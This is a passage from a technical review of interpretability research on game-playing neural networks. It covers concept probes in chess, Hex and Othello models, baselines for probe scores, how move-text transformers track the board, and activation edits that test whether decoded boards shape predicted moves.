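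The word "used" in the title is too strong for this evidence. A network that imitates better players may represent more concepts and also choose better moves without the first causing the second. Decoding comes closer to supporting the study's stated aim of generating hypotheses about what information people rely on.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found that a network's play can change greatly while probe accuracy hardly changes. They studied Maia-2, a single network that receives a player's rating along with the position and predicts the move such a player would make. They collected 1.15 million positions in which the network blunders at its lowest rating setting and chooses the best move at higher ones. On a selection of these positions, Maia-2 chose the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4% at 1800–1999. Probes for 172 yes/no concepts had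 an average accuracy of about 96%, with a typical standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points across the rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

This seems to conflict with the finding that decodability rises with skill, but the networks' differences may explain it. Maia-2 extracts features from the board before the rating has any effect, and the rating then changes only how two later blocks combine those features, so a low rating can do little to erase a concept. A network trained only on weak players' moves, by contrast, may never learn to compute the concept. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a higher rating makes the newer Maia-3 use deeper attention layers, even though its weights stay fixed.

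Jiao and colleagues then tried to recover the better moves at low settings in two ways. First, they froze the rest of the network and retrained its last linear layer to output the best move, separately for each concept. Accuracy in the lowest band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. But a linear layer trained to read the best move from frozen activations is itself a linear probe, so this result shows that the activations contain the information needed to find the move, not that the original network uses it. The second experiment gives better evidence of use. They amplified internal features associated with a concept without changing the weights, and accuracy rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features. The share of moves that failed to deal with the concept (by leaving a threatened piece undefended, for example) fell from 93.7% to 48.6%, compared with 83.8% for random features.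 A stricter control for specificity would amplify the features of a different concept by the same amount.

### Changing the probe

A linear probe's score can fall while the information remains, as with material in AlphaZero's late layers. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) demonstrated this with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. The autoencoder compressed a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and reconstructed it almost perfectly. The reconstruction is built only from those 32 numbers, so they must hold at least as much information as a probe can read from it.

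They tested two concepts throughout the autoencoder's training: whether White has a queen, and whether White's queen is on d1. At the narrow layer, the linear probe's accuracy peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the reconstruction kept rising or had already reached 100%. The narrow layer was still passing on the information, but in a form that the linear probe could no longer decode as well. A neural network probe with two small hidden layers matched the trend in the reconstruction much better.

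In their main experiment, the researchers tested whether probe scores indicate how much a concept matters for playing strength. They trained Stockfish 15.1's network from scratch seven times, once on the full data and six times without any position that contained a particular concept. In every case, they removed less than 14% of the training positions. Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the regular one, and they used its loss in Elo, the standard chess rating, to measure the importance of the missing concept.

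| Concept removed from the training positions | Elo loss |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has a single bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Removing the last concept, which is made up and should be useless, made no significant difference. The bishop pair mattered about twice as much as the knight pair, in line with what chess books teach. But probes decoded the two pairs from the regular network with nearly the same accuracy, so the probe scores did not indicate which pair was more valuable.

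Pálsson and Björnsson compared three kinds of probe (linear, decision tree and neural network) and three ways of reading the score. The table gives the correlation between the result and the Elo loss, and the average error in Elo when they used the result to predict the loss for a left-out concept.

| Probe | Score on the regular network | Regular minus restricted network | Regular minus untrained network |
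|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 (error 9.6) | 0.83 (5.7) | 0.64 (10.5) |
| Decision tree | 0.68 (9.8) | 0.87 (5.8) | 0.67 (10.2) |
| Neural network | 0.73 (8.8) | 0.92 (3.7) | 0.72 (8.9) |

The baseline error is about 10.2 if we ignore the probes and predict each concept's Elo loss as the average of the other five. Predicting it from a linear probe's raw score gives an error of 9.6, which is hardly better. Comparing the regular network with a restricted one improves the prediction meaningfully, whichever probe is used.

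They recommend using a more complex probe and, where retraining is practical, comparing against a network trained without the concept. The evidence for the comparison is stronger than the evidence for complex probes. With only six concepts, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.2 to 0.97, so it can't be distinguished from 0.69. The case for complex probes depends more on the autoencoder, and on Stockfish's network being small and compressing its information heavily. In a larger network, there would be more reason to worry that a powerful probe computes the concept itself rather than reading it from the network. The researchers gave every probe a million positions, and few studies have that many labelled positions.

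For the less important concepts, probes were about as accurate on the restricted network as on the regular one. A probe can therefore decode the knight pair from a network that never trained on a position in which only one side had it, presumably because the network keeps track of knights in general. So high decodability doesn't show that the network learned anything about the concept itself.

Elo loss also reflects more than a network's use of a concept. A network that has never seen one side alone with a queen will misjudge such positions for many reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that removing a concept can also remove useful information that accompanies it. They also checked how the restricted networks valued pieces. The network without bishop-pair examples undervalued the second bishop, the one without knight-pair examples overvalued the second knight, and the one without queen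 advantages valued a queen about half a pawn lower. These changes are sensible and targeted, but they result from changing the training data. Nobody edited the decoded information inside a finished network, so these concepts have been decoded but not shown by intervention to be used.

### Changing the positions

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), tested probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game so that memorised openings are useless. Their network is a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. It plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search, but it plays Chess960 far worse. They trained probes for six strategic concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, on positions from a published test suite. Strong players then chose and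 labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept.

On standard positions, the paper's best probe was between 77% and 86% accurate. Accuracy was typically 70–85% in early layers and fell to 50–65% by layer 15, where 50% is guessing. On the Chess960 positions, the accuracy of probes trained on standard chess fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but its results table shows drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the three kinds of probe, with an average of 7.6.

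Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts, and that its deeper layers become alien to human thinking. The drop on Chess960 has a simpler possible explanation. Lomasov and colleagues fitted the probe's weights to activations from standard positions. If unusual piece placements shift the activations in ways unrelated to outposts, the probe will be less accurate even if the network represents outposts just as well. In the bishop-pair example from the first section, a probe that used the openness of the centre as a stand-in would fail once open centres and bishop pairs stopped occurring together, even if the network still represented the bishop pair.

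Training new probes on Chess960 positions could separate these explanations, since the new probes would recover the lost accuracy if the concept were still there in a slightly different form. When the researchers tried this, accuracy was often even lower. The new probes scored 72.5% for knight outposts, but only 68.7% for advances of the f, g and h pawns, compared with 75.8% for the probe trained on standard chess. The researchers suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret. But having too few examples would produce the same result, and each concept has only 40 positive examples, a fifth of them held out for each test, while the activations have 1,024 dimensions. The small sample also makes the scores imprecise. If a probe correctly classifies 75% of 40 positions, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, nearly as large as the average drop.

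The third kind of probe shows how much the sample size matters. It is a small neural network that reads the activations of all 79 input tokens, while the logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) reads only one. With suitable weights, the neural probe could reproduce the logistic regression exactly, yet it scored about 14 points lower on average on standard positions, so the gap must come from how it was fitted. Pálsson and Björnsson, who used a million positions, found the neural probe the most informative of their three. It is therefore hard to recommend a probe without knowing how many labelled positions are available.

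The decline with depth also has other explanations. This network judges one candidate move at a time, with the move as part of the input, and Lomasov and colleagues recorded activations for the move the network chose. A probe for "advancement of the a, b or c pawn" could therefore do well by detecting that the move starts on one of those files. That information would be easiest to read near the input, where the scores were highest. The paper reports no score for the raw input or for an untrained copy of the network, either of which would help test this explanation. Without them, the results show that these probes transfer imperfectly to Chess960, but they don't establish whether the network's concepts also transfer imperfectly.

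### Behavioural tests in Hex

Lovering and colleagues tested their Hex agent's play with behavioural tests, which are positions that a player can win only by applying a particular concept. The simplest concept in Hex is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the pieces are connected. The researchers placed a bridge on a 9×9 board and connected it to both edges, so that it was the only gap in the player's winning chain. They also gave the opponent a chain that would win if the player replied incorrectly. They built 100 such boards for each of the seven concepts that help a player to connect. The trained agent had learned to exploit all seven concepts.

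The tests need a threat that forces the agent to respond, because it is rewarded for winning but not for winning quickly. In one position where it had three bridges and a certain win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. When the researchers removed the opponent's threat, the pass rate fell, although the agent was usually just winning more slowly. Its worst result was on dead cells, which can't affect the outcome whoever fills them. The trained agent still played in them in 25% of the tests. This may be because even an agent that recognizes a dead cell loses nothing by playing there in a won game. But the agent may also fail to recognize dead cells, which were harder to decode with probes than most other concepts.

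Unlike a probe score, a behavioural test gives evidence that the agent can produce the right move when it matters. It also exposes a network that represents a concept but never acts on it, such as Maia-2 at its lowest rating setting. It doesn't show how the agent arrives at the move. Lovering and colleagues point out that an agent could pass all of their tests for connecting concepts by following one general rule, which is to interrupt an opponent who is about to complete a chain. The pass rates differ somewhat between concepts, which counts against that rule being the whole explanation. In a full engine, the move may also come from the search, with no help from the representation that the probe detects.

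The order of improvement during training illustrates this last possibility. Behaviour began to improve before probe accuracy did, and the search passed the tests earlier than the network's policy alone. The researchers infer that the search finds a concept first and the network learns it later by learning to predict the search's choices, which fits how AlphaZero trains. So for part of training, the agent could use the bridge although a linear probe could barely detect it. Showing a link between probe results and behaviour still takes an intervention, even when the agent does well on both measures at the end of training.

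### Which baselines a score needs

A probe score becomes a claim about the trained network only after several cheaper explanations have failed. Each needs its own comparison.

| Compare the score with the same probe on... | Explanation that a large gap counts against |
|---|---|
| the raw input | The concept was already easy to read from the board |
| an untrained copy of the network | The architecture alone made the concept readable |
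| random labels, or boards with their cells shuffled | The probe can learn arbitrary distinctions |
| a network trained without the concept | General chess knowledge is enough to make the concept readable |

Pálsson and Björnsson found that subtracting an untrained network's score did not help predict a concept's importance, and they call this baseline unhelpful in their domain. It is still worth keeping because it shows how much training contributed to a concept's decodability, even if the concept is unimportant. Leaving it out would be seriously misleading for move-text models such as Karvonen's, because a probe can read most squares from them before the models are trained.

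The shuffled boards are a control from Lovering and colleagues. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, so that each shuffled board held the same information but no longer made sense as Hex. They then ran the shuffled boards through the trained network and subtracted the probe's accuracy on them from its accuracy on real boards. For ladder patterns, which run along the edge of the board, accuracy was high but the difference was small, because the probe could also learn them from shuffled boards. In other cases the control may overstate what the network has learned, since shuffled boards are unlike anything in its training and could disrupt its activations generally. An untrained network on real boards doesn't have this problem, so the two baselines complement each other.

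Probe results also depend on the metric. *Maia-2* (2024), which introduced the network that Jiao and colleagues studied, scores yes/no probes on unbalanced positions with macro F1, a measure that averages performance on the "yes" and "no" cases. These scores can't be compared with Jiao and colleagues' 96% accuracy on balanced positions, even though both come from the same network.

None of the four comparisons rules out that a probe is detecting something else the network computes, such as pieces gathering near a king, instead of the concept itself, such as a mate threat. Ruling that out requires negative examples that resemble the positive ones in everything except the concept. This is fairly easy in Hex, where Lovering and colleagues kept the number of pieces the same and scattered only those that formed the pattern. The rules of chess often prevent such close matches, but carefully chosen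 positions can still change the conclusion. *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* used purpose-built probes to show that a component of Maia-3 first described as a fork detector mostly suppresses pointless knight moves.

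## Do models trained only on move text track the board?

Unlike the networks in the last two sections, a move-text model has to infer where the pieces are from the record of moves. To illustrate this, the table gives five opening moves in ordinary notation and in coordinate notation. Coordinate notation, which chess programs use to communicate, names the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches.

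| Ordinary notation | Coordinate notation | On d5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| e4 | e2e4 | nothing |
| d5 | d7d5 | black pawn |
| exd5 | e4d5 | white pawn |
| Qxd5 | d8d5 | black queen |
| Nc3 | b1c3 | black queen |

Three of these moves end on d5, and only the last determines what stands there. Ordinary notation identifies that piece as a queen but doesn't show that it left d8 empty, while coordinate notation includes d8 but not the type of piece. Castling is harder still to track, because it changes the contents of four squares and "O-O" names none of them.

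Later moves can cancel the effect of earlier ones, so no weighted sum of the moves gives the board position. A linear probe can therefore read the position from a model's activations only if the model has already done most of the computation needed to determine it.

### Prompts as probes

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tested board tracking without training probes. They trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 games in coordinate notation, with each square name as one token, then gave it the starting square of a move and had it predict the destination. For example, after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, they would add "f1", where White has a bishop that can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model answers "g1", it has probably failed to register that the piece is a bishop, and if it answers "g2", it has probably missed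 the white pawn there.

The test used 1,000 positions reached after 51 to 100 moves. The model's first choice was legal 97.7% of the time when the prompt named the piece that actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time when it named another movable piece. With only 15,000 training games, these figures were 74.0% and 65.5%. Part of the gap between the two prompts may have little to do with tracking the board, because the model learned from sensible games and the other piece may have had no sensible move.

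To test whether the model tracked where pieces were, separately from which move it would choose, they trained another version with the moving piece's letter inserted before a random 15% of moves. They could then end a prompt with "N" and check whether the model named the square of a knight that could move. It named a suitable square 100.0% of the time when the prompt gave the type of piece that moved next in the game, and 99.6% of the time when it gave another type.

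These are strong results for a model trained only on move text, but each prompt tests only one piece. The results don't show whether the model represents the whole position at once, or where in the network it does so.

### Mine and yours in Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) looked inside a model trained on Othello, a simpler game than chess. Players take turns placing discs, and each new disc flips any line of enemy discs that it encloses. The researchers trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of squares. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they trained another copy on games that never began with a particular one of the four possible first moves.

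Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced it to 1.7%, but stayed above 25% on an untrained network. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board in a non-linear form.

With discs labelled by colour, linear probes reached at most about 75% accuracy. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the choice of labels caused this low accuracy. When they labelled each disc as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), a linear probe on the same model was 99.6% accurate.

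The difference arises because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when t·m is +1. If the activations contain m as a direction, a linear probe can read it, but it can't multiply m by t. Weights that identify black discs on Black's turn identify white ones on White's turn. The probe can still recognise empty squares, about 53% of the total, and guess the colour of the rest. It would then be right on roughly 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of squares, close to what Nanda and colleagues measured. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply m by t, so part of the non-linearity that Li and colleagues found was probably in the probe.

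Both teams also edited the model's internal representation of the Othello board. In 1,000 test positions, Nanda and colleagues shifted the activations along the probe's directions to flip a disc, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. The model therefore uses the board representation that the probe decodes, at least in Othello and for predicting which moves are legal.

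Li and colleagues had much less success with human games. A model trained on championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and the best non-linear probe had an error rate of 9.4%. They had only about 140,000 such games, so it was unclear whether the weaker results were due to human play or the shortage of data.

### Karvonen's probes

Karvonen suspected that the shortage of data was the cause and turned to chess, where human games are plentiful. He used 16 million Lichess games for training, about 120 times as many as in the larger of Li and colleagues' two human collections. He trained an 8-layer model with 25 million parameters and a 16-layer model with 50 million. Their predicted moves were legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. In a sample of 100 games played by the model, every game had reached a sequence of moves not found in the training data by the tenth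 turn.

His probes put every square into one of 13 classes: blank, or one of six types of piece in either colour. For square i and layer l, the probe computes

P = softmax(A_l · W_{i,l})

where A_l holds the 512 activations after layer l, W_{i,l} is a table of 512 × 13 weights, and the softmax function turns the 13 sums into probabilities. Karvonen fitted one probe for each square at each layer, and did so separately for White's and Black's moves. That makes 2,048 probes for the 16-layer model. He trained them on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which the model had trained on.

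| Model | Squares correct, trained | Squares correct, random weights | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% | 6 |
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% | 12 |

The baseline is high largely because so many squares are empty or still hold their original piece. A probe that always predicted "blank" would be right for at least half the squares, and for about two thirds of them once ten pieces had been captured. A network with random weights also passes on some information about the moves.

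Scores for individual pieces confirm that easy squares explain the baseline but very little of the trained model's score. Karvonen also reports F1, which is high only when a probe misses few pieces and gives few false alarms. In the untrained 16-layer model, F1 was 0.82 for blank squares but only 0.47 to 0.50 for bishops and knights, which tend to leave their starting squares early. In the trained model, it was at least 0.98 for every class. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) also reports that, in chess models, leaving out blank squares and the initial arrangement of the pieces lowered the linear probe's F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98.

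Colour labels cause no difficulty when separate probes are fitted for the two players. The same player is always to move in each set, so labelling pieces by colour is equivalent to labelling them "mine" and "yours", and the probes would succeed whichever way the model coded the pieces. Evidence that chess models use "mine" and "yours" must therefore come from probes that cover both players' turns. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* describes earlier work as finding that linear probes on chess models succeed with those labels and fail with colours.

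Linear probes may work on some chess models without labelling pieces as the current player's or the opponent's. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer model on 94 million games in coordinate notation. They report that linear probes decode the board reliably, even though they labelled pieces by colour and took activations from the last five tokens of each game, which include moves by both players. Unlike an Othello disc, a chess piece never changes colour, so a model could learn a fixed label for it. No one seems to have compared the two kinds of label on the same chess models with the same data.

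Probe accuracy peaked three quarters of the way through both of Karvonen's models, although one had twice as many layers as the other. Karvonen had expected a model to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. The probes of Davis and colleagues were most accurate at layers 7 and 8 of 12. Training rewards only the final prediction, so there may be little pressure to compute the board earlier than necessary.

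### How a transformer could compute the board

A chess program keeps a board in memory and updates it after every move. A transformer can't do this for a whole game, because each update depends on the one before, and the number of layers limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence. Nanda and colleagues point out that this method would require 60 layers for a full game of Othello, and their model has eight.

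Researchers have worked out part of what the Othello model does instead. A square stays occupied once someone has played on it, so the model only needs to check whether the square appears in the list of moves. Attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, do this in the first layer. The vectors they write for a played square point almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 would be exactly opposite). A probe for empty squares is 76.8% accurate before these heads and 98.9% accurate after them. Other heads attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's, which fits the mine/yours coding.

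Chess needs something more complicated, because squares can become empty again. If Black continues the example above with Qa5, the text does not mention d5. To mark d5 as empty, a model has to connect the move to a5 with the queen that captured on d5 earlier. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) studies this problem in a GPT-2-style transformer trained on chess transcripts and proposes an algorithm for how the model computes the board.

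Toshniwal and colleagues also found that their transformer relied on looking back over the game. A player can find the legal moves almost entirely from the current position, but the transformer did worse when they restricted its attention to the last 50 tokens, or 25 moves counting both sides. With 50,000 training games, the share of legal answers fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary and can't look back, scored 73.8%.

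If a model represents the board and not just the list of moves, its activations should be similar when different move orders lead to the same position. For example, 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 and 1.c4 e6 2.d4 Nf6 produce the same board. Davis and colleagues collected positions reached by at least ten different move sequences and compared the final activations for each position with activations in general. Activations for the same position were more alike at every layer, by about 0.5 to 1 standard deviations in early layers and more than 5 in some of the deepest.

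The increase with depth is what one would expect if the model gradually builds a representation of the board from the moves. But sequences that reach the same position usually share many moves and have similar lengths, and comparing their activations with activations in general doesn't control for this. A better control would use sequences that share just as many moves but end in different positions.

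A model can predict moves before it has worked out the full board. In Othello, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these endgames, which suggests that it combines several methods. The next section covers Karvonen's edits to the decoded board in chess, which test whether the model uses that board.

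### Correct squares and correct boards

A probe that is right about 99.6% of squares can still get many boards wrong. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, the chance of a perfect board would be

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77

so nearly one board in four would contain a mistake. For the 8-layer model, at 99.1%, the figure would be 56%.

In practice, errors on the same board are correlated. A model that misplaces a knight will usually get two squares wrong, the knight's actual square and the one where the model puts it. An accuracy of 99.6% per square means an average of 0.256 wrong squares per board. If every imperfect board had exactly two wrong squares, 12.8% of boards would be imperfect. At the same accuracy, the share of perfect boards could be anywhere from 74.4%, if no board had more than one error, to 99.6%, if every square were wrong on the imperfect boards.

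Legal play doesn't prove that a model tracks the whole board either, since the legality of a move depends on only some of the squares. A model could misplace a rook in one corner and still make a legal pawn move elsewhere. Davis and colleagues report that their model recommended legal moves 99.9% of the time, and that most of its illegal ones came right after a pawn promotion. Promotions are rare in the training data, which is another reason to expect errors to cluster.

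Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, tested whether networks could track complete positions, using a benchmark built from 10 million Lichess games. They trained the networks to output the position after every move as 75 labels, with one for each square and 11 for whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant captures and move counters. A position counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right. Unlike Karvonen's networks, these had the correct board as a target throughout training, so the results show what an architecture can learn with that help.

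A transformer with about 8 million parameters got 99.45% of labels right on human games, but it got every label right in only 74.4% of positions. If its errors were independent, that second figure would have been 66%, so the errors cluster slightly. Positions with at least one error had 1.6 wrong labels on average.

The benchmark compares this transformer with three recent recurrent networks, which update a running summary after each move instead of accessing earlier moves directly. It also tests them on games of random legal moves. Random games last 328 moves on average, counting both sides' moves, compared with 69 for human games, so Walker and Lyons made a second version of the random games, cut to human lengths. The table gives the percentage of positions that were entirely correct.

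| Architecture | Human games, about 8M parameters | Human games, about 40M | Random games cut to human length, about 40M | Full random games, about 40M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.4 | 99.96 | 97.4 | 72.9 |
| SLiCE | 96.6 | 99.95 | 96.6 | 73.5 |
| Mamba-3 | 98.1 | 99.99 | 99.0 | 81.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.1 | 99.96 | 98.7 | 61.2 |

The recurrent networks are far better at the smaller size, which reverses what Toshniwal and colleagues found for the LSTM. The comparison isn't direct, because the newer networks update their summaries more flexibly and trained on many more games, with the answers supplied. At the larger size, all four are almost perfect on human games. Accuracy stays above 99.9% on positions that never occurred in the training games, so this isn't simple memorisation.

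Tests on random games reveal errors that tests on human games miss. Every move in the random games also occurs in the training data, so the difficulty comes from unfamiliar combinations of moves and, in the full games, from length. Between steps 240 and 260 of the full random games, the large transformer gets 99.6% of labels and 73% of whole positions right. Between steps 400 and 420, it still gets 96% of labels right, but only 0.04% of positions. If the errors were independent, about 5% of positions would be correct, so the dependence between errors lowers the position score here. A label that is wrong in nearly every late position would have this effect, and the move counters are likely candidates because human games seldom last that long. Gated DeltaNet gets all 64 squares right in 87.4% of positions in the full random games, so the counters certainly account for much of its low score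 there.

Karvonen's 99.6% accuracy was measured only on human games. Players' habits make some squares easier to predict than they would be from the rules alone. Black's king, for example, rarely crosses to White's side of the board. Running the same probes on random legal games, and scoring whole boards as well as individual squares, would show how much of the accuracy depends on these habits.

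## Does editing the decoded board or skill estimate change the moves?

In Othello, editing a model's activations to flip a disc changes which moves the model predicts. Karvonen tried the same kind of experiment on his two chess models. He edited the activations to remove a piece, left the text of the game unchanged, and checked whether the model's next moves were legal on a board without that piece. He also edited the model's estimate of how strong the players were, which should affect its choice among legal moves.

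### Deleting a piece

The board edit starts from the model's most likely next move, for example a white pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen takes the probe for c2 and picks out its 512 weights for "white pawn". He scales this vector to length 1 and subtracts a multiple of it from the residual stream:

x′ = x − αp

where p is the scaled vector and α is the strength of the edit. He does this at five of the larger model's 16 layers with α = 2.0, and at four of the smaller model's eight with α = 1.5. The input text still implies that the pawn is on c2. He then samples five moves from the edited model and checks whether each would be legal with the pawn gone.

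The deleted piece is the one the model was about to move. Karvonen explains in a blog post on the experiments, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, that deleting a random piece would leave most moves legal, so an edit that had no effect on the model could still score well. The table gives the share of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

| Model | Edit | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
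|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Piece subtracted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | None | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Piece subtracted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The unedited model still scores 40.5% on the altered board because its sampled moves don't always use the deleted piece. The edit raises the score to 92.0%.

The fall on the original board, from 99.9% to 85.4%, is partly a sign that the edit worked. With the c2 pawn gone, a white queen on d3 can move to c2, which is illegal in the actual game. At least 6.6% of the edited model's moves (92.0 − 85.4) must be legal only on the altered board. These moves help to rule out the explanation that the edit merely makes the model less likely to move that pawn. Suppressing the pawn's moves would make other moves more common, but it should not cause the model to start moving its queen to c2.

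Legality is a weak test of whether the moves suit the altered board. If the deleted piece is White's queen, White is now losing and should probably play quite differently, but any legal pawn move counts as a success. Karvonen didn't compare the edited model's moves with those the unedited model would play in a real game that reached the altered position. His result shows that the decoded board constrains which moves the model produces, but it doesn't show that those moves are good on the altered board.

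The Othello test was stricter because the model had to add newly legal moves as well as drop illegal ones. When Nanda and colleagues erased a disc instead of flipping it, the average number of errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. This test wouldn't work on a model trained on human chess games, which gives many legal moves almost no probability because people rarely play them.

### Side effects and failed edits

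After Karvonen deletes the c2 pawn, the probes for other squares also become less certain about where White's pawns are. Some interference of this kind is unavoidable. If q is the probe's weight vector for a white pawn on b2, its reading after the edit is

q · x′ = q · x − α(q · p)

so the reading stays the same only if q and p are perpendicular. Each set of 64 probes has 64 × 13 = 832 weight vectors, and a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 that are all perpendicular to one another. The changed readings don't show how much the interference affects the model's moves, because the model may not use exactly the directions that the probes use.

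The model keeps moving the deleted piece if the edit is too weak and writes random characters if it is too strong. Karvonen tried many strengths for each move, and in about 98% of cases at least one gave legal moves. This is an upper limit, since he had to see the moves before choosing the strength. He also tried setting the strength automatically so that the probe's reading for the deleted piece always reached a fixed value, but this did 1–2 percentage points worse than using one strength throughout.

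Adding the probe's vector for an empty square lowered the success rate, even though the square is empty on the altered board. A probe's weights are good for telling the 13 classes apart, but they aren't necessarily the best vectors for writing a class into the activations.

The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. Without edits, 41.0% of the model's moves were legal. Editing only one layer of the 8-layer model lowered that to 7.7% at the first layer, raised it to 85.5% at the fifth, and left it almost unchanged at the last, at 42.5%.

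### How large the edit should be

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the best strength also depends on how far the game has gone. They studied a 12-layer model trained on games in coordinate notation, and scaled each edit to the size of the activations:

x′ = x + η · ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ · u/‖u‖

Here u is the negative of the probe's vector for the piece, ‖u‖ is the length of u, and LayerNorm is a standard step that rescales the activations. At η = 1, the edit is as long as the rescaled activations. The researchers added up the probability that the model gave to all legal continuations on the altered board, instead of sampling moves.

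They varied η from 0 to 2 over the first 25 moves of 500 games. With a well-chosen value, such as 0.3, about 92% of the probability went to legal continuations. The range of values that works is narrow, and for move number x its centre is roughly

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ

which falls towards 0.3 within a few moves. The first move is an exception because it needs a larger edit and tolerates one that is much too large. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that the activations hold more detail later in the game, which a large edit would overwrite, but they present this as a conjecture.

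In one of their examples, the model gives a probability of 0.764 to moving White's king's pawn before the edit. Erasing that pawn with η = 1 shifts probability to the d2 pawn, which receives 0.39, and the knight on g1, which receives 0.30. Both are sensible pieces to move at the start of a game.

### A random control and a rearranged opening

Karvonen reported no control for his board edit, such as a random vector of the same length. Davis and colleagues added one in a larger study of the same kind of model, with about half a million edits at η = 0.5. The model's first choice stayed the same after 98.75% of edits with a random vector and 0.05% of edits with the probe's vector. The probe edit raised the share of probability on continuations that were legal on the altered board from 41.0% to 88.8%.

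They also tried adding the model's own activations from six tokens later in the game. The model then put only 55.0% of its probability on moves that were legal on the original board, and 62.0% on moves that were legal on the later one. These activations encode much more than the position of one piece, and adding all of that information at once apparently left the model with a mix of the two boards.

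The random vector is a useful control but an easy one to pass, as the two-number network in the first section showed. A better control would be the vector for a different piece, or for the same piece on another square. The board edit changes the chosen move and passes the random-vector control, but nobody has reported testing it against these closer alternatives.

One example in the same study provides some of this missing evidence. After 1.e4 d5, the model gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the d5 pawn with White's e4 pawn. Davis and colleagues then edited the model's activations by subtracting the vectors for black pawns on d5 and e7 and adding those for black pawns on d7 and e5. The edited activations should represent the position after 1.e4 e5, where White's e4 pawn is blocked and has nothing to capture. After the edit, the model gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn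 and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

The edit made the e4 pawn's moves unlikely by changing the black pawns around it, without subtracting the e4 pawn itself. This is hard to explain as the suppression of one piece. The example also shows that legal moves alone aren't evidence of normal play. In human games that begin 1.e4 e5, White usually plays Nf3 next, so a model trained on such games would probably prefer moving the knight to moving the d2 pawn. The edited model seems to follow the rules of the new position without playing it as it would in an ordinary game, possibly because the text still contains Black's real move, d7d5, which attention heads can read.

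Davis and colleagues report in the study's preprint that edits work best between layers 3 and 7, although probe accuracy in this model peaks at layers 7 and 8. They suggest that an earlier edit comes before the model has computed the relevant information, and that a later one comes after other layers have already used it. Success also varies by piece and square. Among edits to black pieces, those to queens on White's back rank were least successful, especially on a1, which Davis and colleagues suspect is connected to the model's difficulties after pawn promotions.

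### Sparse autoencoders as editing tools

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. If one feature represented only a white pawn on c2, editing with it might avoid the side effects of editing with a probe's vector. Davis and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each layer of their model. Each autoencoder turned 768 activations into 12,288 features, about 14 of which were active on average.

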